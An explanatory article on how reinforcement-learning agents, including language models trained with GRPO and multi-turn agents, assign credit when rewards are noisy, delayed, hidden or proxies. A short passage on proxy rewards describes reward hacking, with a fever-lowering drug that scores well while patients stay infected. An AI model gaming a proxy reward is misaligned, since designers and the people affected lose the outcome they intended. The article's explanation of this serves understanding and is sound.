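# Training agents when no signal says whether an action was right

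## What an agent learns from the result of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. After it acts, the program receives a number, called a reward, that measures how well things went, and it adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more common. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and they now use it to train language models on mathematics and coding. Unlike in most other machine learning, nobody tells the program which action was correct. In the definition given by the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the learner has to try actions to find out which ones bring high rewards, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

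### The basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and the state is the situation it faces at a given moment. A state could be a chess position, or a mobile robot's location and remaining battery charge. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be anything from a small lookup table to a large neural network, and it often gives each action a probability. The reward is the number that the agent receives from the training process.

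An agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards from a given moment on. Designers often discount later rewards. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to explore, uses the textbook's formal definition, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return.

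The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. Reward and value often come apart. A robot that collects rubbish earns nothing for driving to its charger, but with a nearly flat battery the charger is a valuable place to be, because hours of collecting can follow. The training process hands out rewards directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience. (A related quantity, the advantage, is how much better an action is, in expected return, than the policy's average choice in that state.)

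This scheme applies to language models with little change. *RePO* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked answers, defines the terms in the usual way: the state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself. The reward typically arrives once, at the end, as a 1 or a 0. A rollout is one sampled run of the policy, which here means one complete answer.

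*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the common training recipe, which repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a 1 if it matches the known solution and a 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then changes the model's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If the model gets two of eight answers right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The recipe also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. Every token in a right answer gets the same upward push, even the tokens in a muddled line that didn't stop the model from reaching the solution.

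### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, somebody labels each example with the correct output. If the program guesses "stork" for a photograph labelled "heron", it can adjust towards "heron". A reward scores only the guess the program made. If "stork" earns 0, the program still doesn't know which of several hundred other birds is correct.

Sutton and Barto distinguish instructive feedback, which is the same whatever the learner does, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken. Evaluative feedback doesn't show how that action compares with the alternatives. A reward of 6 could be the best available or the worst, and the agent can only find out by trying other actions.

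An agent choosing between two actions can turn rewards into labels by treating a success as proof that its action was right and a failure as proof that the other one was. According to *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of university lecture slides, this rule works if one action succeeds more than half the time and the other less than half. If both mostly succeed, the agent gets stuck on whichever it is using, even if the other is better. If both mostly fail, it switches back and forth between them. An agent that keeps a separate average of the rewards for each action avoids both problems.

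### A right choice with a bad result

An agent might have to choose between two drugs for an infection. Drug A cures 70% of patients and drug B cures 50%. The reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. If the agent picks A and the patient does not recover, the reward is 0 even though A was the right choice. If the agent picks B, it has a 50% chance of getting a reward of 1 for the worse choice.

Trying each drug once barely helps. If A cures 70% of patients and B cures 50%, and one patient takes each drug, then A cures and B fails with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. B cures and A fails with probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The drugs tie the other half of the time, and when one does win, it is the wrong one 30% of the time. Larger trials are more reliable. B still comes out ahead about 5% of the time with 25 patients on each drug, but well under 1% of the time with 100 on each.

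An agent can do this averaging as it goes along. In the simplest method that Sutton and Barto describe, each new reward moves the estimate for the action by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / n

where n is the number of times the agent has now tried the action. Say A has cured seven of its first nine patients, so that its estimate stands at 0.78. The tenth patient stays ill, and the estimate drops to 0.70. The agent has learned something from the failure (in this case it has landed on the true figure), but at no point has it worked out whether the tenth prescription was a mistake.

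Part of the difficulty is that "a good action" has three meanings, which are easy to run together:

- The action was the best in expectation, given what the agent knew when it acted. For an agent that knows the cure rates, A is good in this sense whatever happens to the patient. For an agent that has seen only one failure with A and one cure with B, B may be the reasonable pick.
- The action turned out well. B does so for half of its patients.
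- The action did what the designers wanted.

The last of these can fail even when the other two appear to hold. Suppose the hospital has no test for the infection and records a cure whenever the fever has gone by the third day. The ground truth, the fact that the designers want the reward to reflect, is whether the infection has cleared. The fever reading is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for one nobody can compute or observe. A third drug that lowers fever but doesn't affect the infection would have the highest expected reward and would turn out well on the hospital's records nearly every time, but the patients would still be infected. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. This can happen without anything like cunning, since an agent that averages its rewards will settle on the fever drug for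 the same reason it would otherwise settle on A.

### People also grade decisions by their results

Asking a person whether the doctor chose well does not avoid the problem, because people are not very good at judging a decision separately from its result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that show this.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain and his physician went ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70 points. Students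 rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many repeated a rating they remembered, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. A second experiment, with 41 participants and a finer scale, found the same pattern.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, in which case a death would be fair evidence of a bad decision. The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could have no such extra knowledge. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and 40 participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The decision to gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings varied with the gamble's result even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 averaged 15.1 if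 the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

The remaining two experiments tested what people would do with such judgements. In the fourth, participants predicted greater competence from physicians whose patients did well, even though they knew that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation. The effect was small, about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but Baron and Hershey had counted only people who said that results ought not to matter. In the fifth, 111 students considered whether to let a classmate choose decks of cards for them, with a red card winning money for both. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then from an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate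 had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to change decks, whereas the winning classmate changed decks after drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

These were small samples of students, but the central result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating on the original seven-point scale was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The study used a single scenario and had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so it can't show whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them. In 1988, seven of the eight students asked after the first experiment said that they should not take results into account. Most of the online participants thought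 that they should, and only 44 leaned towards saying that they should not. Those 44 also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

Baron and Hershey allow that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when the odds are unknown and similar decisions will come up again, as with repeated draws from the unknown deck. The bias is letting the result count when the judge already knows the odds. A learning agent usually doesn't know the odds and will face similar decisions again, so it can rationally learn from results. But a training method, or a human rater who supplies the reward, goes wrong by treating a single result as settling whether an action was right.

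### Where the gap comes from

An agent cannot tell from a reward alone whether an action was right. It does not see what the untried alternatives would have led to, and the result also depends on chance and on the agent's later actions. The reward may also be hidden, or may not measure what the designers wanted.

When a patient takes drug A, nobody usually learns what drug B would have done. Baron and Hershey point this out, and only in their gambles could they tell people the result of the option not chosen. An agent can fill in some of the missing information by trying other actions on later occasions, and an experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates what happens if it doesn't. They generated 2,000 random problems with ten actions each. An agent that always chose the action with the best average so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others,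 its first samples of the best action were disappointing, and it never tried that action again. It earned about 1 point per step, when 1.55 was possible. An agent that chose at random 10% of the time usually found the best action, but its random choices meant that it could never take that action more than 91% of the time. When the actions are treatments, exploring in this way means giving some patients a worse treatment.

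Chance also caused much of the trouble in those problems, since the early samples misled the agent only because the rewards were noisy. Repeated trials can correct such errors, provided that the situation recurs. An agent may face the same choice between two drugs thousands of times, but it may see a particular middlegame chess position or half-written proof only once.

The result of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. A chess player can make a strong move, blunder twenty moves later and lose. A language model can set up a problem correctly and make an arithmetic error in the last line. Because the final score covers the whole sequence, it doesn't show where the errors are. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a paper on an alternative way to train language models, lists this among the main limits of the usual method.

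The reward can also be missing or measure the wrong thing. When an agent chooses drugs for patients, it gets no reward if a patient never reports back, and the hospital may record fevers instead of recoveries. Treating more patients, exploring more and keeping better records all help the agent estimate its expected reward. But if that reward is the fever reading, they make the agent more certain of the drug that best lowers fevers, even if another drug would cure more patients.

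## Separating an action's effect from luck and from later actions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a result. Most solutions start from expected returns, which average over luck and later choices.

### Action values and advantages

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to following its policy. The state value V(s) is the same expectation when the policy picks the first action too. The advantage is the difference between them:

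A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.5. "Bet" wins a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives nothing. Rewards are not discounted, and the policy picks each option half the time. Then Q is 0.5 for safe and 0.4 for bet, V is 0.45, and the advantages are +0.05 for safe and −0.05 for bet.

These advantages depend on the current policy. If the agent switches to always playing safe, V rises to 0.5, so the advantage of safe drops to 0 and that of bet to −0.10, although the options have not changed. A poor action has a positive advantage if the policy's usual choices are worse, and if an agent already plays perfectly, every action it takes has an advantage of 0.

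Q is also calculated as if the agent will keep making its current mistakes. Suppose a chess player can sacrifice a piece for an attack that wins if she finds the right follow-up and loses if she doesn't. She finds it 10% of the time, while a quiet alternative wins 40% of the time. The sacrifice has the lower Q, so training will make her less likely to choose it. Its advantage would become positive if she learned the follow-up, but she may have stopped trying the sacrifice by then.

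An agent doesn't know V or Q and has to estimate them. One useful quantity for this is the temporal-difference error, which compares the agent's prospects before and after one step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error is the reward for the step, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If a chess position was worth 0.5 before a move and is worth 0.7 after the opponent's reply, the error is +0.2, and the player can learn from it long before the game ends. When the value estimates are accurate, the average error over many tries of the same action in the same state equals the advantage. A single error may be far from that average because it depends on which state the agent reached.

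### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive an exact breakdown of a single return. They start from two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. Both had the same expected winnings when they chose their numbers, so the draw explains the whole difference. To extend this to longer sequences, they treat chance as a second player, "nature", which picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. Nature's moves have an advantage of their own:

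B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

The effect of luck is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states its action could have led to.

The derivation takes two steps. Along one episode, add up the temporal-difference errors, each discounted by γᵗ. Every state's value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the value of the starting state, which leaves

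Σ γᵗδₜ = G − V(s₀)

where G is the return. The second step splits each error. The advantage Aₜ equals rₜ + γE[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ), so it differs from the error only in using the average next state instead of the actual one. The gap between them is γBₜ, which means that δₜ = Aₜ + γBₜ. Therefore

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ + γBₜ)

In every episode, the return equals the return the agent could expect at the start, plus the effects of its own actions and of chance. Pan and Schölkopf assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so chance enters only through the next state. In the safe-or-bet problem, a win is therefore a state from which the agent goes on to collect a reward of 1.

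| What happened | V at the start | Action (A) | Chance (B) | Return | Return minus V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Bet and win | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.60 | 1 | +0.55 |
| Bet and lose | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.45 |

The bet itself contributes −0.05 whether it wins or loses. A basic learning method can use only the last column. After a win, which happens on 40% of bets, it wrongly makes betting more likely. The average is still correct, since 0.4 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = −0.05.

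Later actions get separate terms too. Suppose a chess player starts with a 0.50 chance of winning. A strong move raises it to 0.65, and a weak reply from the opponent raises it to 0.70. The player then blunders, which cuts the chance to 0.10, and the opponent wins. The terms are +0.15 for the strong move, +0.05 for the weak reply, −0.60 for the blunder and −0.10 for the opponent's last moves. Added to the initial 0.50, they give the return of 0. A method that used only the return minus the starting value, −0.50, would discourage the strong move as much as the blunder.

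The agent still has to learn the values before it can use the breakdown. To calculate that chance contributed +0.60 to a win, it needs to know that bets win 40% of the time, and if it knew that, it could already tell that betting was the worse option. To learn the values, Pan and Schölkopf fit estimates of V, A and B to recorded episodes so that the equation's terms add up to each observed return. They also require A to average zero over the policy's choices and B to average zero over the possible next states. They prove that the true functions give the best fit, and that no others fit equally well if the recordings can include every possible transition. But the constraint on B depends on how likely each next state is, so in practice the agent also has to learn a model of those probabilities.

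With the fitted method, each episode provides information about every state it passes through. In one of the paper's toy problems, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the agent makes a choice. Simple averaging estimates the value of each starting state separately, even though what happens in the third state matters equally to both. The fitted method shares information about the third state between the two estimates, which converged faster than those from simple averaging or the simplest temporal-difference method.

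### What averaging costs

An agent that can't isolate an action's effect in one episode can repeat the action, at a cost that depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Suppose two actions each either succeed or fail, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. A common standard for a trial is that it should report a nonexistent difference only 5% of the time and detect the real one 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of trials of each action is

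n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 70% and 50%, as with the two drugs in the previous section, this comes to about 90 trials of each. For 52% and 50%, it comes to about 9,800. The number of trials is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as many.

These figures roughly indicate how much experience it takes to detect a small effect, and a single move in a long game may well change the chance of winning by only a percentage point or two. They aren't estimates of how much training an agent needs, because learning agents don't run a significance test before each update. An agent can make thousands of small adjustments, many of them wrong, and still improve overall. If a position never recurs, the agent has to rely on value estimates that generalise from similar positions.

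Temporal-difference errors reduce the noise. The full return minus V(s) includes the luck and the choices of every later step, whereas the error for one step includes only that step's luck. The drawback is that the error depends on the agent's own value estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews as part of a survey of credit assignment for language models, is a compromise between the two:

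Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is the one-step error when λ is 0 and the full return minus V when λ is 1. Values in between have less noise than the full return but add some error from the estimates.

### Hindsight baselines

Many training methods change an action's probability in proportion to the return minus a baseline, usually V(s). Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took, because its contributions to the update then average to zero across actions. A baseline that predicts more of the return leaves less noise in the update.

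An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add information that arrives later. In their example, Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team-mate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice thought both equally likely, her ordinary baseline is 0, so the win reinforces everything she did, including her mistakes.

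A hindsight baseline takes Megan's skill into account. Suppose strong and weak team-mates are equally common, and a team wins 90% of its games with a strong one and 10% with a weak one. With a strong team-mate, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a win gives Alice a signal of only +0.2. The baseline reduces the average squared signal over many games from 1 to 0.36.

This works only if, given the state, the hindsight information is independent of the agent's action. Megan's skill meets this condition because nothing Alice did in the game made Megan a strong player. Alice's play did help produce the half-time score, so a baseline that used the score would subtract part of the effect she is trying to learn. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the average update stays correct and the average squared gap between the return and the baseline can't increase.

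The safe-or-bet problem illustrates both sides of the condition. Suppose first that the bet is on a horse race that runs whether or not the agent bets, and that the agent always sees the result. The baseline is then 0.75 if the horse wins (the average of 0.5 and 1) and 0.25 if it loses (the average of 0.5 and 0). A winning bet now gives a signal of +0.25 and a losing bet −0.25. The average for betting is still −0.05, and the average squared signal over both actions is about half what it was. (The signal for playing safe becomes noisier, but the reduction for betting outweighs this.) The sign is still wrong on the 40% of bets that win, because betting was the better choice in those races, so even with hindsight the agent has to average over races.

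Now suppose a dealer draws a card only when the agent bets, so a card on the table reveals that the agent bet. The baseline is 1 after a winning card, 0 after a losing card and 0.5 when there is no card, so the signal is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for hindsight information that isn't independent of the action. It multiplies the baseline by the action's probability before the information arrives, divided by its probability afterward. This keeps the average update correct, but the ratio adds noise and can leave the signal noisier than an ordinary baseline would. The correction also fails if the information rules out an action the policy could have taken, as the dealer's card does.

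The designer or the agent therefore has to find information that predicts the return without revealing the action. Designers sometimes know what to use, such as the opponent's private observations when they train an agent to play the video game StarCraft II. Mesnard and colleagues instead have the agent learn a summary of later events, under a constraint that keeps out information about its own action.

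### Rerunning an episode with the same luck

With a simulator, researchers can change an action and replay the episode with the same luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a coin flip. The return is 100 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, plus 1 if the agent picks the better of two actions. With separate flips, meeting the earlier 80% standard would take about 39,000 trials of each action. If both actions face the same flip, one run of each gives a difference of exactly 1.

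A method published by Li and colleagues in July 2026 records an episode, replaces a random subset of its actions with new choices from the same policy, and simulates what would have followed. The simulation reuses the recorded chance events as long as its state and action match the recording, and draws new ones where they differ. The change in return measures the joint contribution of the replaced actions. The method divides this contribution among individual actions using Shapley values from game theory, which average what each action adds to every group of actions it could join. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting credits leave the average policy update unchanged, so the method's benefit is less noise in the updates.

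They tested it on a small task that separates skill from luck. Each episode lasts 100 steps, with two actions available at each step. The first action selects either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines an early reward, and later actions don't matter. The best policy takes the skill branch and then makes the correct final choice. But an agent that acts at random averages about 0.5 on either branch, so choosing the skill branch has almost no advantage until the agent gets better at the final action.

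Li and colleagues compared the new method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm; REINFORCE, a much simpler one; and eight earlier credit-assignment methods. They ran each method 50 times and counted a run as a success if the agent picked the best actions with more than 90% probability for 200 episodes in a row. Without added noise, several of the other methods matched or beat the new one, which Li and colleagues attribute to its using only one simulated rerun per episode. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, so the noise in the whole return had a standard deviation of nearly 30. The new method then outperformed all the others, including Mesnard and colleagues' hindsight baseline, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed.

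In a related task, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. The new method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode also required a rerun, so it used about half as much simulation in total.

The results were less favourable on a task with little luck and a long delay. The agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row for a reward at the end, and could stop at any point for a smaller reward. The simplest temporal-difference method struggles with such delays because each episode moves information about the final reward back by only one step, so a chain of 25 steps takes about 25 episodes. Li and colleagues gave every method one successful episode to learn from. The performance of all the earlier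 methods had collapsed by a length of 15. The new method kept learning on longer chains, but only if it also replayed its most informative episodes more often. It used 16 reruns per episode, and lost its lead when the comparison included these in the total amount of simulation. Its performance also declined on the longest chains, where random replacements nearly always broke the successful sequence.

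Li and colleagues built these tasks to isolate the problems their method addresses, and the tasks are all tiny by current standards. The method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used in cases like the choice between two drugs.

### One score for every token

Language-model training often uses a much cruder form of credit assignment. The recipe described in the previous section, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training compares their scores, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For N answers with rewards R₁ to R_N, and leaving out the division by the spread of the scores, the advantage of answer i is

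Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

and every token in the answer gets this same number. The group average stands in for V, the model's expected score on the question, so there is no need to train a separate network to estimate values. Because the average includes the answer's own score, it isn't quite independent of the action. The effect is mild: with eight answers and no division by the spread, the average update points in the right direction but is one eighth too small. A variant called RLOO leaves the answer's own score out of its average.

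Pan and Schölkopf's equation shows that GRPO does not separate one token's effect from the effects of the others. When a model writes a solution without tools, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the environment contributes no luck and B is always zero. Any apparent luck comes from the model's random sampling of later tokens. The return minus V is therefore the sum of the advantages of all the tokens in the answer, and GRPO assigns that whole sum to each token.

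Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem. It picks a good substitution, which raises its chance to 60%, writes a confusing line that lowers it to 50%, and then recovers and gets the right answer. These steps contribute +0.35, −0.10 and +0.50, which add up to +0.75. If the group's average score is also 0.25, every token gets the full +0.75, including those in the confusing line. Over many samples, answers with that line will succeed less often than answers without it, so training can eventually discourage it, but this takes the same kind of averaging as the drug trials.

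PPO tries to give each token its own advantage, using a learned value function. According to Zhang, it is notoriously difficult to train a value function that is accurate over thousands of tokens, and this has pushed researchers towards methods like GRPO that don't use one. VinePPO also avoids a learned value function. It stops at intermediate points in an answer, has the model write several continuations from each, and uses their average score as the value at that point. However, the number of extra continuations grows with the length of the answer.

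### Long agent tasks

A single score is much less informative when a model works as an agent, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next over many turns. Zhang's survey (April 2026, updated to the end of July) covers 69 papers, 56 of which propose a credit-assignment method. It reports that a typical solution to a grade-school maths problem takes 200–800 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000–30,000 or more. Agents on SWE-bench, a test built from bugs in real software projects, take 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. If such an agent calls the wrong tool on its third turn and fails, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later turns as much as the mistake.

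It is hard to say how much the number of turns alone matters. Zhang at one point estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but elsewhere rejects any universal multiplier. The latter position is easier to defend, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' effects are related. There is direct evidence of trouble in at least one system, RAGEN, where agents trained on a single final score fell into repeating the same safe actions.

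Agent tasks differ from maths problems in more than length. Luck can affect the outcome, because a web page may have changed or a tool may time out. Most turns are routine while a few decide the outcome, and it may be impossible to check whether a search was a good idea before seeing what it finds. The agent also sees only part of its environment, such as the files it has opened. When a turn leads nowhere, the agent may have chosen badly, may have lacked information it couldn't get, or may have been right to investigate what turned out to be a dead end. Zhang finds that most current methods don't distinguish between these cases.

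The most direct remedy is to assign credit to whole turns. ArCHer (2024) trains one network to estimate the value of each turn and uses those estimates to train the model's choice of tokens within the turn. AgentPRM also learns turn values from temporal-difference errors, and reports that this needed one eighth as much data as estimating them from repeated continuations. GiGPO extends GRPO's comparison to individual steps. It finds steps in different episodes that began from the same state and compares how they turned out. GiGPO beat ordinary GRPO on a simulated household task and a simulated shopping task.

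Some methods give the network that assigns credit more information than the agent has. SWEET-RL's network sees the correct answer and the rest of the episode during training, while the agent still has to act without them. In other methods, such as HCAPO and C3, a language model looks back over a finished episode and estimates what would have happened if a turn had gone differently. This is much cheaper than rerunning the environment, but the estimate is only as good as the model's guess about events that never took place. (Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are another approach, covered in a later section.)

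CARL trains only on the decisions where the policy was most uncertain. In its developers' tests, it performed as well as training on every decision, with 72% fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to a decision's importance, since an agent can be undecided between two equally good options or confident about a serious mistake.

Zhang proves that if a record of past episodes leaves out something that influenced both the action and the result, it may be impossible to tell from the record even whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose a log lists whether an agent restarted a server before each job and whether the job succeeded. The agent restarted the server exactly when a warning light was on, but the log doesn't mention the light, and every job succeeded. Restarting may have been harmless, and the jobs with the light on would have failed without it. Or it may never have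 been necessary, and would have ruined the jobs with the light off. The log would be identical in both cases, so more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

Running both actions from the same restored starting point, with enough repetitions, shows which one is better. But resetting an agent's environment can take seconds to minutes, and some actions, such as sending a message, may be impossible to undo.

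The evidence for all these remedies comes mostly from separate studies that used different models, tasks and budgets. Zhang audited 42 papers in full, not chosen at random, and only 10 of them reported results from repeated training runs. Zhang also found no systematic study of whether a fixed computing budget is better used on many episodes with one crude score each or on fewer episodes with more precise credit. Zhang conjectures that crude scores may work better for short reasoning problems, and that precise credit becomes worth the extra computation as tasks get longer.

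## What can be learned when the reward is hidden or false

The methods in the previous section assume that the agent sees its reward and that the reward is accurate, but often the reward is hidden or false. An email filter rarely gets feedback on whether anyone wanted to read a message it deleted, and a faulty sensor can report a success that never happened. What an agent can still learn depends largely on whether two situations that call for opposite actions would look the same to it.

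### Seeing a signal instead of the loss

Partial monitoring is a mathematical model of learning from signals that may reveal little about how well an action went. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes it as a game over n rounds, defined by two tables. The loss matrix L lists the loss from each action under each possible outcome, and the feedback matrix Φ lists the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables, and an adversary fixes the sequence of outcomes in advance. If the learner picks action a and the outcome is i, the learner loses L(a, i) but sees only Φ(a, i).

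Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject each item from a production line. The inspector may also be able to send an item to a laboratory instead, at a cost of c.

| Action | Loss if the item is good | Loss if the item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 |
| Test | c | c |

The standard measure of performance is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

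Rₙ = Σ L(aₜ, iₜ) − min over a of Σ L(a, iₜ)

If 300 of 1,000 items are bad, accepting everything gives a loss of 300, so an inspector with a loss of 340 has a regret of 40. Low regret therefore means that the inspector did about as well as someone who had known from the start which fixed action to take, even if the inspector made many mistakes. Worst-case regret is the expected regret of the best possible strategy against the sequence of outcomes hardest for it.

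To find the best action, the learner only needs to estimate differences between losses. A pair of actions a and b is globally observable if some function v, which assigns a number to each combination of an action and a signal, satisfies

Σ v(k, Φ(k, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i) for every outcome i

where the sum runs over all actions k. With such a function, the learner can try actions at random and combine the signals into an unbiased estimate of the difference. For accepting versus rejecting, the difference is −1 for a good item and +1 for a bad one. If accepting an item reveals its quality, v can be −1 for "accepted, good", +1 for "accepted, bad" and 0 for a rejection.

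Local observability is stricter. Two actions are neighbours if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. Accepting is best while fewer than half the items are bad and rejecting is best beyond that, so the two are neighbours unless a low-loss test is the best choice in between. Two neighbours are locally observable if v can be 0 for every action except those two and any others that are equally good whenever the two tie for best. The learner can then compare them without trying anything clearly worse than both.

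A whole game is globally or locally observable if all its pairs of neighbours are. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the worst-case regret of every finite game falls into one of four classes:

- It is 0 if the game has no neighbouring actions, because one action is then best whatever happens.
- It grows as √n, up to logarithmic factors, if there are neighbours and the game is locally observable.
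- It grows as n^(2/3) if the game is globally but not locally observable.
- It grows in proportion to n in all other games.

In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), Antos, Bartók and colleagues had already proved this for almost all games with two outcomes. The cases that stayed open longest involved actions that are never the only best choice but may still provide useful information.

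### The inspector's three situations

If accepting an item reveals its quality, the game is locally observable and regret grows as about √n. A rough calculation explains the rate. Say that accepting costs Δ more per item, on average, than rejecting. The inspector needs about 1/Δ² accepted items to detect this and loses an extra Δ on each, or 1/Δ in total. The worst gap is one that takes nearly all n rounds to detect, which is about 1/√n, and the total is then about √n. Smaller gaps are harder to detect but cost less to get wrong. (Antos and colleagues give a mirror-image example in which an orchard can sell an apple without learning whether it is rotten, or taste it and lose the sale.)

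Suppose the inspector can learn an item's quality only from a test that costs 1. Each test is clearly worse than the better of accepting and rejecting, even when those two are nearly equal. After m tests, the inspector knows the share of bad items to within about 1/√m, so a wrong choice based on that estimate could add about 1/√m to the loss on each of n items. The total loss is roughly m + n/√m, which is smallest when m is about n^(2/3).

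In Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam-filtering example, regret grows as n^(2/3) only if c, the loss from testing an item, is more than 1/2. If c is 0.4, testing is the best action whenever between 40% and 60% of items are bad, so the inspector loses nothing extra by testing in the cases that are hardest to judge, and regret again grows as about √n. Regret measures only the loss beyond that of the best fixed action, so the inspector can have low regret and still lose 0.4 on item after item.

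In the last situation, nothing reveals an item's quality. Imagine one production line on which every item is good and another on which every item is bad. The inspector sees the same thing on both and so behaves the same. Accepting an item is a mistake on the bad line and rejecting one is a mistake on the good line, so over n items the expected losses on the two lines add up to n. On at least one line the inspector expects to lose n/2 or more, while the right fixed action would have lost nothing.

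For a million items, these rates give a regret of about 1,000 with free feedback on accepted items, about 10,000 with expensive tests and at least 500,000 with no feedback. The first two figures ignore constants and logarithms. Regret per item shrinks towards zero in those two cases, but not without feedback.

The same mathematics applies to some current AI systems. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, consider a service that answers questions with either a cheap, weak language model or an expensive, strong one. If it sends out the weak model's answer, it never learns whether that answer was right. If it pays for the strong model, it can compare the two. This is the orchard's problem again, so √n regret is possible, and they give an efficient algorithm that also takes the content of each question into account.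 However, they count the strong model's answer as correct by assumption. When the strong model is wrong, the service learns to match its errors. (A later section covers training that buys a limited number of checked answers.)

### When the supervisor leaves the room

Partial monitoring treats each round separately, but an agent's actions can also affect whether it sees its rewards later. A robot might have to carry a sensor, or fetch someone to watch. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced monitored Markov decision processes to cover such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and penalties. After each action, the agent receives either the true reward or a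 blank from the monitor.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is unchanged because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent's goal is to maximize the full return, including the rewards it can't see.

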